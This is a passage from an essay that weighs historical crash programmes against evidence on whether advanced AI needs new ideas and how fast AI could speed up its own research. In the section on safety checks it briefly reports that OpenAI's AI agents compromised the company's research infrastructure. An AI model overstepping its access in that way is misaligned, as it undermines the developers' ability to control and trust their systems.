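Forecasts of a COVID-19 vaccine were also mostly too pessimistic. In April 2020 a New York Times feature started from the usual timetable for vaccines, which pointed to the 2030s, and showed how many years various shortcuts might save. Before the pandemic, an economic model for CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, had assigned a higher risk of failure to technologies with no licensed product. Both relied on the record of earlier vaccines, nearly all of older types. Fauci's forecast of 12 to 18 months was much closer, probably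 because his agency had helped design Moderna's vaccine and he knew how much of the work was already done.

Penicillin is a clear counterexample to the idea that insiders forecast better than people who rely on averages. The biochemists who thought they could soon synthesise it were among the best in the world. Some of the optimism had gone by April 1944, when the main contracts were only a few months old. Swann cites a trade newspaper's report from that month in which Adams warned that synthesis was not "just around corner". This was presumably the chemist Roger Adams, who had advised OSRD on the programme.

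The table sets these forecasts beside what researchers still lacked when experts made them.

| Goal and date of forecast | What experts expected | What was still missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic power, 1933 | No prospect (Rutherford) | Any reaction that could sustain itself | Chain reaction in 1942 |
| Atomic bomb, early 1941 | Possible, but not soon (American uranium committee) | Enough uranium-235 or plutonium, and a bomb design | Tested in 1945 |
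| Penicillin from mould, 1941 | Doubtful in the long run | Higher yields in deep tanks | Adequate stocks by 1944 |
| Synthetic penicillin, about 1943 | Feasible in a reasonable time | The structure of the molecule, and a way to make it | Full synthesis in 1957 |
| COVID-19 vaccine, early 2020 | 12 to 18 months (Fauci), or many years | Proof that the vaccine protected people | Authorised in December 2020 |

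The missing items predict the results better than the experts' expectations do. People succeeded within the crisis when they lacked quantity, yield or a trial, but took longer when they lacked the identity of a molecule or a reaction. This pattern is somewhat suspect, because anyone who fills in the third column today already knows the outcome in the fourth. The wording can easily mislead. "A bomb design" sounds like ordinary engineering, but it turned out to include the plutonium crisis of 1944.

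The remedy is to write the list down beforehand. Engineers at NASA and the US Department of Defense routinely do something similar. According to McNamee and Ledley, they rate a technology on a nine-stage scale, from the first report of a basic principle to proof that the finished system works in use. Such a rating is public and dated, so people cannot quietly revise it once they know the result.

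Such a rating describes how much work remains, but it is a poor guide to how long a crash programme will take. A uranium bomb would have scored near the bottom of the scale in January 1940, because physicists had published the principle of fission but built nothing. Synthetic penicillin would have scored about as badly in 1943. The important difference was that Frisch and Peierls could estimate from known physics that a bomb would be small enough to use, whereas no chemist at the time could have calculated penicillin's structure.

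## Whether advanced AI still needs new ideas

Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI is now more like the uranium bomb in 1940 or synthetic penicillin in 1943. Advanced AI here means systems that can do most intellectual work, including research. Many people call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions vary. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI models, describes AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

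Nearly all leading AI systems are large language models (LLMs). Developers train a large network of simple computing units to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. They then train it further by rewarding it for good answers, a method called reinforcement learning. Most of these networks use the transformer, a design from 2017.

If this recipe needs only refinement and more computing power to produce advanced AI, then AI is at the engineering stage, and D in the model T = D + E/k is close to zero. If the recipe will fall short however much people spend on it, advanced AI needs a conceptual breakthrough, meaning a new idea about how to build or train systems.

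### The abilities that critics say are missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, said in Seoul in October 2026 that the next breakthrough would not come from LLMs. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere. He granted that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, which he thinks involve fairly predictable sequences. Most events in the physical world are much harder to predict.

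LeCun's alternative is a "world model", a system that learns physical rules and causes and uses them to predict what an action will do. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun considers LLMs a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI. A robot that could do an unfamiliar household task without special training would be good evidence that someone had supplied the missing ability.

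The comparison with a teenager is a little unfair, because a teenager has spent sixteen years learning how objects move before learning to drive. But LLMs also train on vastly more text than a teenager has read. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that developers have made much progress in getting models to learn from fewer examples. He thinks they have mostly given the models more and better data.

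LeCun could also be right about cars but wrong about advanced AI as defined here. A system that cannot drive might still do most of the work of a lawyer, a programmer or a mathematician. It would have more trouble with research that requires handling laboratory equipment.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to the way LLMs learn. A trained model's internal settings normally stay fixed while people use it, even if it works something out during a task and writes it down. Further training on new material can also erase older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Sutton says that "all learning is continual" and puts LLMs at roughly a quarter of intelligence. A system would convincingly meet his standard if it did a job for a year, got steadily better at it from experience, and kept the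 skills it started with.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thinks the crucial ability AI still lacks is original thinking. In *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, 程 (2026) describes the "Einstein test" that Hassabis proposed in February. Researchers would give an AI only scientific knowledge from before 1901 and see whether it could work out Einstein's 1905 results, including special relativity, without hints. LLMs have already solved famous open problems in mathematics, but this test would require a new theory of nature.

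The test would be hard to run fairly. People wrote far less before 1901 than they have since, so a model trained only on the older texts might fail for lack of data. Any later text included by mistake could also reveal the answer.

Hassabis doesn't think this gap means a long wait. For years he said AGI was at least five to ten years away. Early in 2026 he shortened this to three to five years, and by October he expected it in two to three, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) adds that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome.

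LeCun and Sutton also think they know roughly where to look for the answer. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind a training method he helped develop. Both men have founded companies to pursue their approaches, so they have a reason to sound confident. If they are right, AI research is closer to a directed search than to waiting for an unforeseen discovery. But a directed search can take a long time, as it did for synthetic penicillin.

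### The case that known methods are enough

OpenAI has made the boldest claim for present methods. Latent Space reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI sells LLMs, so it is no more neutral than the critics.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that developers can still improve LLMs by adding computing power, and that they have little reason to risk a different approach while this continues. If progress stalls, he expects them to try the many existing proposals. They could also give a promising one enormous computing power immediately, whereas the transformer took five years to reach a successful commercial product, mostly because developers had to scale it up.

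Radar only partly supports this. Bell had a cavity magnetron design in its files but evidently didn't recognise its value, and still got its working magnetron from Britain.

Alexander also tries to estimate how long a missing breakthrough would take, using a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. If all you know is that t₀ years have passed since the last such event, the chance of waiting at least another t years is

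t₀/(t₀ + t).

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. The rule therefore gives an even chance of a comparable idea within nine years and a 25% chance within three, since the chance of none arriving in three years is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%. For an idea as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years. He concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should not assume it is far off.

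The numbers depend heavily on which past events one counts. More seriously, the rule gives the chance that some important idea will appear, but that idea may not be the missing one. Someone using the rule in 1934 could have predicted another great discovery in nuclear physics within a few years, but could not have known that the discovery would make a bomb possible.

Others doubt that developers can find enough data. If a model needs millions of recorded examples of every job, collecting them could take years or decades. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that such obstacles would slow a rapid acceleration in AI progress but probably not stop it. The essay is about how fast AI could improve once it helps to improve itself, so it is only indirect evidence on whether present methods can bring AI to that point.

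*What comes after AGI?* (2026), an essay by Genewein, a researcher at Google DeepMind, treats scaling and new paradigms as separate routes from AGI to more capable systems. It also lists self-improving AI and better coordination between AI agents as routes.

### What the tests show

ARC Prize designed its ARC-AGI-3 test to measure how well a system copes with something new. It consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and guess the goal. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and, according to ARC Prize, 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

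The two setups differ mainly in how the model retains information. In the standard one, the model has to select which notes to carry forward. In the adapted one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between steps, and the software condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for declaring the AGI era based on GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% in the adapted setup, when the same model scored 62.7% in the standard one.

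That is a fair criticism of the announcement, but going from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months is still remarkable. Some of the early failure also came from the software around the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by changing how the software handled its memory. The low early scores therefore didn't prove that the models needed a new idea.

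GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and in the adapted setup the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. The model also wrote each game's rules in its own compact notation and used them to plan, which is at least a simple version of the world model that LeCun says LLMs lack.

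These results are weaker evidence against Sutton. The model learns the rules of a game while playing it, but its settings do not change as they would in a system that learned continually. It scores lower when it has to choose its own notes, which suggests that memory is still a weakness. The games are also closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that the model is AGI.

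It is hard to tell whether the improvement needed a new idea. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and large investments in several kinds of training. Latent Space calls the model "lightly looped", which presumably means it passes information through some layers more than once. If so, OpenAI changed the design as well as the scale. By mid-November Google and Anthropic also had models above 97%. Either any crucial idea spread very fast, or several groups could reach the same point from what they already knew, as with radar in the 1930s.

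Models look less capable when tested on real work. The research group Epoch AI tests them on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. They note that companies sometimes train models for a particular benchmark, and that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade.

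Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models the following month and found that none met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These faults resemble what Hassabis means by a lack of original thinking, and they matter a good deal if advanced AI must be able to do research.

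These results don't show whether improvement requires a new idea or more training. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, compared with 65% for its predecessor in October, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, the same as its predecessor. If the two rounds were comparable, one company made rapid progress on this work within months and another made none. That seems more like uneven refinement than a barrier that stops every company, but the sample is small and the tasks come from one organisation.

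### Where past improvements came from

The history of LLMs is another kind of evidence. If most past progress came from small refinements, further refinements will probably keep working, but if it came from a few large ideas, progress might stop when their benefits run out.

Researchers usually measure the value of a new method by how much less computing power it needs to match an old one. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They treated each improvement as worth the same at every scale, because their data suggested that any effect of scale was negligible.

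Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which methods had produced this gain. They took a small transformer and removed its modern improvements one at a time. Most of these had made less than a twofold difference, and together they came to less than tenfold. They then trained transformers of various sizes alongside LSTMs, the older kind of network that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing power used.

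A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose that an old method's avoidable error falls with computing power C in proportion to C^(−a), and a new method's error falls in proportion to C^(−b). The new method can then match the old one with less computing power, by a factor that grows in proportion to

C^(1 − a/b).

If a and b are equal, the advantage is the same at every scale. If b is, hypothetically, one and a half times a, the exponent is one third, and a thousandfold increase in computing power makes the advantage ten times as large. In that case, a company that only buys more computers every year will appear to be discovering better methods.

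The table shows the results Gundlach and colleagues got when they extended their measurements to the scale of 2023. Because the gains multiply, the last column gives each gain's share of the logarithm of the total.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
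| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

Together these come to about 3,360 times, leaving a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues infer that progress has come in rare jumps separated by long periods of refinement, and that future progress may depend on fundamentally new designs.

The first part of this seems well supported, but the second does not follow so easily. The transformer appeared in 2017, and six years later developers were still getting more out of it by spending more, so one large idea can evidently produce gains for years. The table shows that conceptual breakthroughs have mattered a great deal in AI, but not that the next stage needs another one.

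The measurements also rest on very small models, with at most 29 million parameters. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, objects that the extrapolation spans a factor of about 100,000 in computing power. He still takes the finding seriously, and now thinks that almost all estimates of this kind, including his own, were misleading. His best guess is that software improves by a total factor of 10 a year, but he thinks the factor could easily be anywhere from 2 to 50.

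Ho was suspicious partly because GPT-2, from 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released nearly six years later, look fairly similar as algorithms. With a tenfold improvement each year, the later model should have been about a million times as efficient. He thinks much of the difference came from better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, had already argued this.

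In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using seven published recipes for building a model, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, and tried each recipe on the public data collections of each year. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They warn against concluding that the recipes hardly mattered, because many of the changes were meant to stop very large models from failing during training, a benefit that a test on small models could not measure.

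The best evidence for scaling comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026). *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* compares the scores of 809 LLMs on a test of general knowledge and reasoning with the computing power used to train them. Among the best models, computing power explained 80 to 90% of the performance. The computing power used to train top models grew nearly 5,000-fold during the period studied, while shared improvements in method had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computing power. Methods mattered more for smaller models. The computing power that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell about 50-fold.

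These results fit the engineering view of AI very well, but nearly all the models were transformers. Comparing them cannot show how much the transformer itself contributed, just as comparing magnetron factories would reveal little about the value of inventing the magnetron. The data also end in March 2025, and developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, which neither Gundlach and colleagues nor Patel and Han tested.

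Reinforcement learning shows how hard it is to separate ideas from scale. The basic method is decades old. Millidge credits recent algorithmic breakthroughs with making it work on LLMs, but adds that it also needed models that already succeeded at a task often enough to earn some reward. Earlier scaling therefore helped make the old method useful.

The methods developers found may also have depended on what they were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Gundlach and colleagues' finding but suggests that researchers may have developed methods that favour large scale because they expected more computing power every year. With a fixed supply, they might have found methods that made better use of small training runs. Similarly, the war changed what radar engineers counted as a good valve. Past progress is therefore an uncertain guide to what researchers could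 do under different pressures.

On this evidence, D seems fairly small for much ordinary intellectual work, where known methods are still improving quickly. D is much less certain for learning from long experience and for original research, where the tests are poorer and the models still have obvious faults.

### Methods that work before anyone can explain them

AI developers often know what to build without knowing why it should work, so their field only partly fits the description of mature science. Nobody has a theory, like the one behind Frisch and Peierls's estimate, for calculating how large an LLM must be to do original research, or how it must be trained.

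Developers have scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of past training runs. These laws are useful but can be wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how performance depended on a model's size and the amount of training data, and recommended using most of any extra computing power to make models larger. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues recount that later researchers traced the error to the small scale of Kaplan's experiments and to details such as which parts of the model he had counted. Meanwhile, developers had built impressive models without knowing the best way to divide computing power between size and data.

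Smaller choices have caused similar surprises. Many researchers thought one standard training method was inherently worse than another for transformers, until others found that the right settings nearly closed the gap. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the improvements they had tested and expected a combined gain of 21.7 times over an LSTM, but they measured a gain of 7.9 times.

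The existing-science view is therefore hard to apply to AI. Someone could reasonably call the science mature because the methods work, or immature because nobody can fully explain them. The same was true of Watt's steam engine in 1780. AI researchers often work like chemists screening compounds for a drug, an approach that can succeed without a theory as long as the test is quick and measures the right thing.

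Neither condition clearly holds for the abilities still in dispute. Finding out whether a system learns well from a year of experience could take a year, and ARC Prize is still exploring how to test for open-ended innovation. Small experiments may also lead researchers to reject good ideas because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, a method could make small models worse and large ones better. The flaw in the plutonium gun likewise became apparent only after engineers had built a reactor.

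## What an emergency AI programme could and could not speed up

Most people who propose an emergency AI programme think the necessary ideas already exist. They want the government to run a single large, publicly funded effort with a deadline, as it did for the atomic bomb. Such a programme could save time only where a lack of money, equipment or organisation slows AI development, or where the programme could help researchers find new ideas faster.

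### The proposals

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which it defined as systems that match or beat people in every kind of thinking. Thórisson's *Laughable Madness* reproduces the text. The commission recommended that Congress fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that determines which orders suppliers must fill first. Both measures would help companies build more of what they already know how to build.

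Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted something similar a few months earlier in "The Project", part IV of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the American government to have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might work with the Defense Department much as Boeing does.

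Aschenbrenner supports a government AGI project because he thinks that private companies cannot keep their models safe from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should control something so powerful. These reasons have little to do with inventing anything, and someone could accept both and still doubt that a government project would produce AGI any sooner.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is probably the closest the United States has come to such a programme, but it aims to apply AI to other problems, and any improvement in AI itself would be a by-product. According to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), the goal is to use AI to double American scientific productivity within a decade. In its first year the mission started 297 research projects at 369 institutions.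 Researchers on one project will apply AI to designing, licensing and building nuclear plants, and those on another plan to simulate up to a billion situations on the electricity grid in a day.

The mission is also small compared with the Manhattan Project. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the department received more than 5,000 submissions for a $293 million round of funding and announced $159 million in new awards in October 2026. Outside partners have contributed $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing, far more than either sum. In the Second World War, by contrast, money mostly went from the government to its contractors.

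Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that Darío Gil, who directs the mission, has spent months asking Congress for more funding. Gil has also rejected reports that his office is diverting money from other research to the mission, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. If the reports were right, some of the new work would displace other science, as radar work did when physicists left nuclear research for it.

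### What a national programme could buy

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated how large a model a national programme could train, measuring training in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP in a year, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025. The Apollo programme cost about 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

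The computation available for a training run can be estimated by multiplying the amount spent on chips by the operations per second that a dollar buys, the length of the run, and the fraction of the chips' capacity that the run uses. Berg and Ho got about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with $244 billion a year for three years and a run of 100 days. They also added up the chips that American companies were likely to own anyway, which gave about 3 × 10²⁹. Their final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4 and some 500 times the largest training run up to mid-2025.

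The chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Large power plants have typically taken about five years to build. But companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and Berg and Ho think a government with emergency powers could claim enough of it.

They estimated in July 2025 that the programme would reach this scale about two years early, in two and a half years instead of four and a half. In the model T = D + E/k, that makes k about 1.8 for computing power. This speedup is useful but far smaller than the wartime one, which compressed the development of an entire industry into about three years.

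The gain is modest because the private sector was already moving quickly. Berg and Ho found that the programme's budget was close to an extrapolation of existing trends in chip sales. They attribute about half of the gain, roughly a year, to pooling rival companies' chips under one organisation.

The estimate could also be too generous. Berg and Ho assumed ample money and political support, and they point out that developers need time for test runs before they can trust a very large run. The emergency itself could slow the programme. Berg and Ho warn that it might be a war over Taiwan, which could make it harder for Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, to supply them.

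### Can a crash programme work without a theory?

In 2019, Martin and Halina argued that crash funding worked for the bomb because physicists started from well-understood principles. They thought a crash programme for AI would be "a much riskier investment" because nobody understood the principles of intelligence in animals or machines. They also thought the goal was too vague. Everyone on the Manhattan Project knew that the bomb worked after the test in July 1945, but AI researchers did not agree on how they would recognise general intelligence if they built it.

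Kristinn Thórisson, who founded the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, made a harsher version of the argument in reply to the commission. He calls present-day AI "theory-free" and compares its developers with the alchemists of the 1100s, who had tools but no theory of matter and could not have made gold however much money they had. He quotes John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, who wrote in 1983 that human-level AI would need "fundamental conceptual advances". Thórisson thinks this is still true and predicted that a huge programme would only produce a "linear and disappointing continuation" of existing AI.

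This prediction now looks wrong. Companies have since spent far more than the Manhattan Project cost, mostly on the methods he dismissed, and their models now solve famous open problems in mathematics. The comparison with alchemy fails because AI developers have usually got better models by spending more, while alchemists got no closer to gold. The developers' scaling laws also gave investors a rough idea of how much the next tenfold increase in computing power would improve the models, though these laws are not a theory of intelligence.

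Martin and Halina's warning is still reasonable for the disputed abilities, such as original research and learning over a year. Nobody has a curve showing how much computing power would produce them. Their point about the goal also applies, since OpenAI's president says that AGI has arrived and many researchers disagree. A programme with no agreed test for success could declare success too early or keep funding the wrong work.

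### How much slack is left

The biggest change since 2019 is in funding. Martin and Halina put the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $30 billion in modern dollars and saw no AI project close to that. DARPA, the American military's research agency, had promised $2 billion for AI over five years. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), citing a Bloomberg count.

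That is about a hundred times the cost of the Manhattan Project, but the comparison overstates the companies' effort, because the total combines five firms and includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Annual figures are fairer. A Fortune article from October 2026 reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion in capital spending this year and Alphabet up to $205 billion. Not all of this is for AI either, but each firm's budget is close to the $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho allotted to their whole hypothetical programme.

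Governments had much more room to raise spending in earlier crises because they had spent so little beforehand. The pandemic raised American spending on mRNA vaccines more than ninetyfold. A similar increase in AI spending would be impossible now because it would exceed the output of the whole economy.

An emergency programme could save more time by changing how the work is organised. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the companies' chips would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. Pooling would also let researchers learn what their rivals already know. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to hide information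 "that could accelerate other AI developers".

If that is right, developers are probably spending part of their time rediscovering what a competitor already knows, like the separated groups of scientists that worried Bush. A merged programme could end some of this duplication. But Aschenbrenner's version would put the researchers under constant monitoring at a secure site, where they would hear less from universities and other countries. And if all the best researchers worked for one organisation, there might be nobody outside it to pursue a method it had dropped, as happened with the gas centrifuge during the war.

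Safety checks also take time, and a national programme in an emergency might be tempted to skip them. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had compromised its research infrastructure. According to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company shut down a system it used for training, restored it with more restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release.

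The COVID-19 trials set a precedent for shortening safety checks, but the FDA knew from the records of earlier vaccines how soon most harmful effects appear. Nobody has comparable records for AI systems that are more capable than any before them, so it is much harder to say which checks an emergency programme could safely cut.

Dropping safety checks might not save much time either. In August OpenAI restricted its newest model, Astra, because it might have dangerous hacking abilities. This delayed work on Astra, but research on other models sped up. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power researchers gave to Astra fell by 59% in the week after the restrictions, but they made up for about 85% of the drop by shifting to other models.

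### Mathematics by ten thousand agents

The strongest argument against Martin and Halina is that AI may now speed up discovery, which this section has so far assumed happens at a human pace. Aschenbrenner expects a hundred million AI systems to take over AI research and make "a decade's leaps in a year". Even if advanced AI requires an important idea that no one has had yet, researchers with such help might find it soon.

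The most dramatic evidence of what AI can speed up comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since 2000, a $1 million prize has been on offer for showing whether a smooth flow can break down and reach infinite speed. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer checked it.

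If all the agents worked the whole time, they put in 880,000 hours, which would take one person 500 years at 1,760 hours a year. An hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's, and many of the agents presumably followed routes that led nowhere. But no wartime government could have hired 10,000 specialists in fluid equations for four days, because there were never that many.

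A theorem is new knowledge, though not a fact about nature in the way that fission is. Mathematicians had looked for this one for decades, had stated the question precisely and could recognise a correct answer. The result is therefore very good evidence for the directed-research view, but much weaker evidence that AI can find something nobody has thought to look for.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's credit for the method, saying the company took it up after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster had entered into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Terence Tao recounts in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) that in November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, produced with a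 great deal of help from AI, that a flow can break down even without an outside force.

Whether this case is evidence that AI speeds up discovery depends largely on who is right. If the method came from Buckmaster, people supplied the crucial idea and the agents worked out the details extremely fast. That would be more like Megaw turning Randall and Boot's magnetron into a reliable valve than like inventing the magnetron. If OpenAI is right, its agents found both the idea and the details. Buckmaster's own use of AI suggests that finding ideas and working out details are becoming difficult to separate in practice.

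The company's next release shows more clearly how often such a system succeeds. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

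### Why AI research is harder to speed up

A success rate of 9% is excellent if failures are cheap. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, then each success costs c/p on average, which at 9% is about eleven times the cost of one attempt. Suppose that an attempt at a proof costs $100, including the checking. A success then costs about $1,100. If an attempt instead means training a model for $10 million to see whether a new method works, a success at the same rate costs about $110 million. (Both prices are invented.)

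AI researchers usually can't avoid such tests, because they can't prove in advance that a training method will work. They have to train a model and measure the result. Small tests can be misleading, so a promising idea eventually needs an expensive one.

It is also hard to train AI to have good research ideas. Developers improve a model at mathematics by rewarding correct answers. *Does AI speed up research?* points out that they cannot easily reward an original idea this way, because to find out whether it was good they would have to replay the years of technology that grew out of it. The essay also argues that doubling the number of researchers does not double what they find, because the best are much better than the rest at choosing what to pursue. If so, ten thousand agents with ordinary judgement might contribute less to AI than the same number contributed to fluid equations.

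OpenAI itself names computing power as a limit on progress, and expects the tasks that AI does worst to take up more and more of researchers' time. A standard formula shows how much this could matter. If AI makes a share s of the work m times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the work as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/m).

If AI made the tasks that take up 80% of research time ten times as fast, research as a whole would go about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, research could go at most 5 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, as Aschenbrenner expects, AI would have to remove at least 90% of the time it takes, including most of the time that researchers now spend waiting for experiments.

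AI could help relieve the shortage of computing power by designing better chips or speeding up the building of data centres, but physical construction is slow to change. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that both experts and superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, thought a large acceleration in building computing power unlikely. They expected faster progress mainly in post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. In both groups, the median forecast gave a threefold acceleration only about a one in five chance, even if AI came to beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. They made these forecasts in 2025, before agents did much of the work at AI companies.

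### What happens inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete the tasks that its researchers hand them. Between March and October, the share that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate, rather than from better agents.

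The results also varied greatly by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time when watching training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing code to run finished models. Writing such code is engineering, so the work does not divide neatly into engineering for AI and ideas for people.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. This suggests they valued a given share of computing power more than the same share of staff, which fits the view that computing power is the tighter limit. However, the question was hypothetical, and all the respondents work for a company that sells these agents.

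OpenAI's interviews reveal more about discovery. Researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, according to The Rundown AI. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, though they still complained about the agents' judgement. It is unclear whether any of these insights was a conceptual breakthrough or a useful refinement, but this is the best direct evidence so far that AI contributes ideas to AI research.

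A small METR team tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic, spending eleven weeks on company data and interviews with about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4.

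Anthropic's own figures seem to imply a smaller effect. The company estimates that its model Claude led 26% of AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If Claude had done that 26% instantly and people had done the rest at their old speed, the whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. The two estimates are easier to reconcile if AI also helps with work that people lead. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that the quickest way to speed up research for now is for people and AI to work together, so that researchers learn sooner whether an idea is any good. AI could speed up discovery this way even if it had no good ideas of its own.

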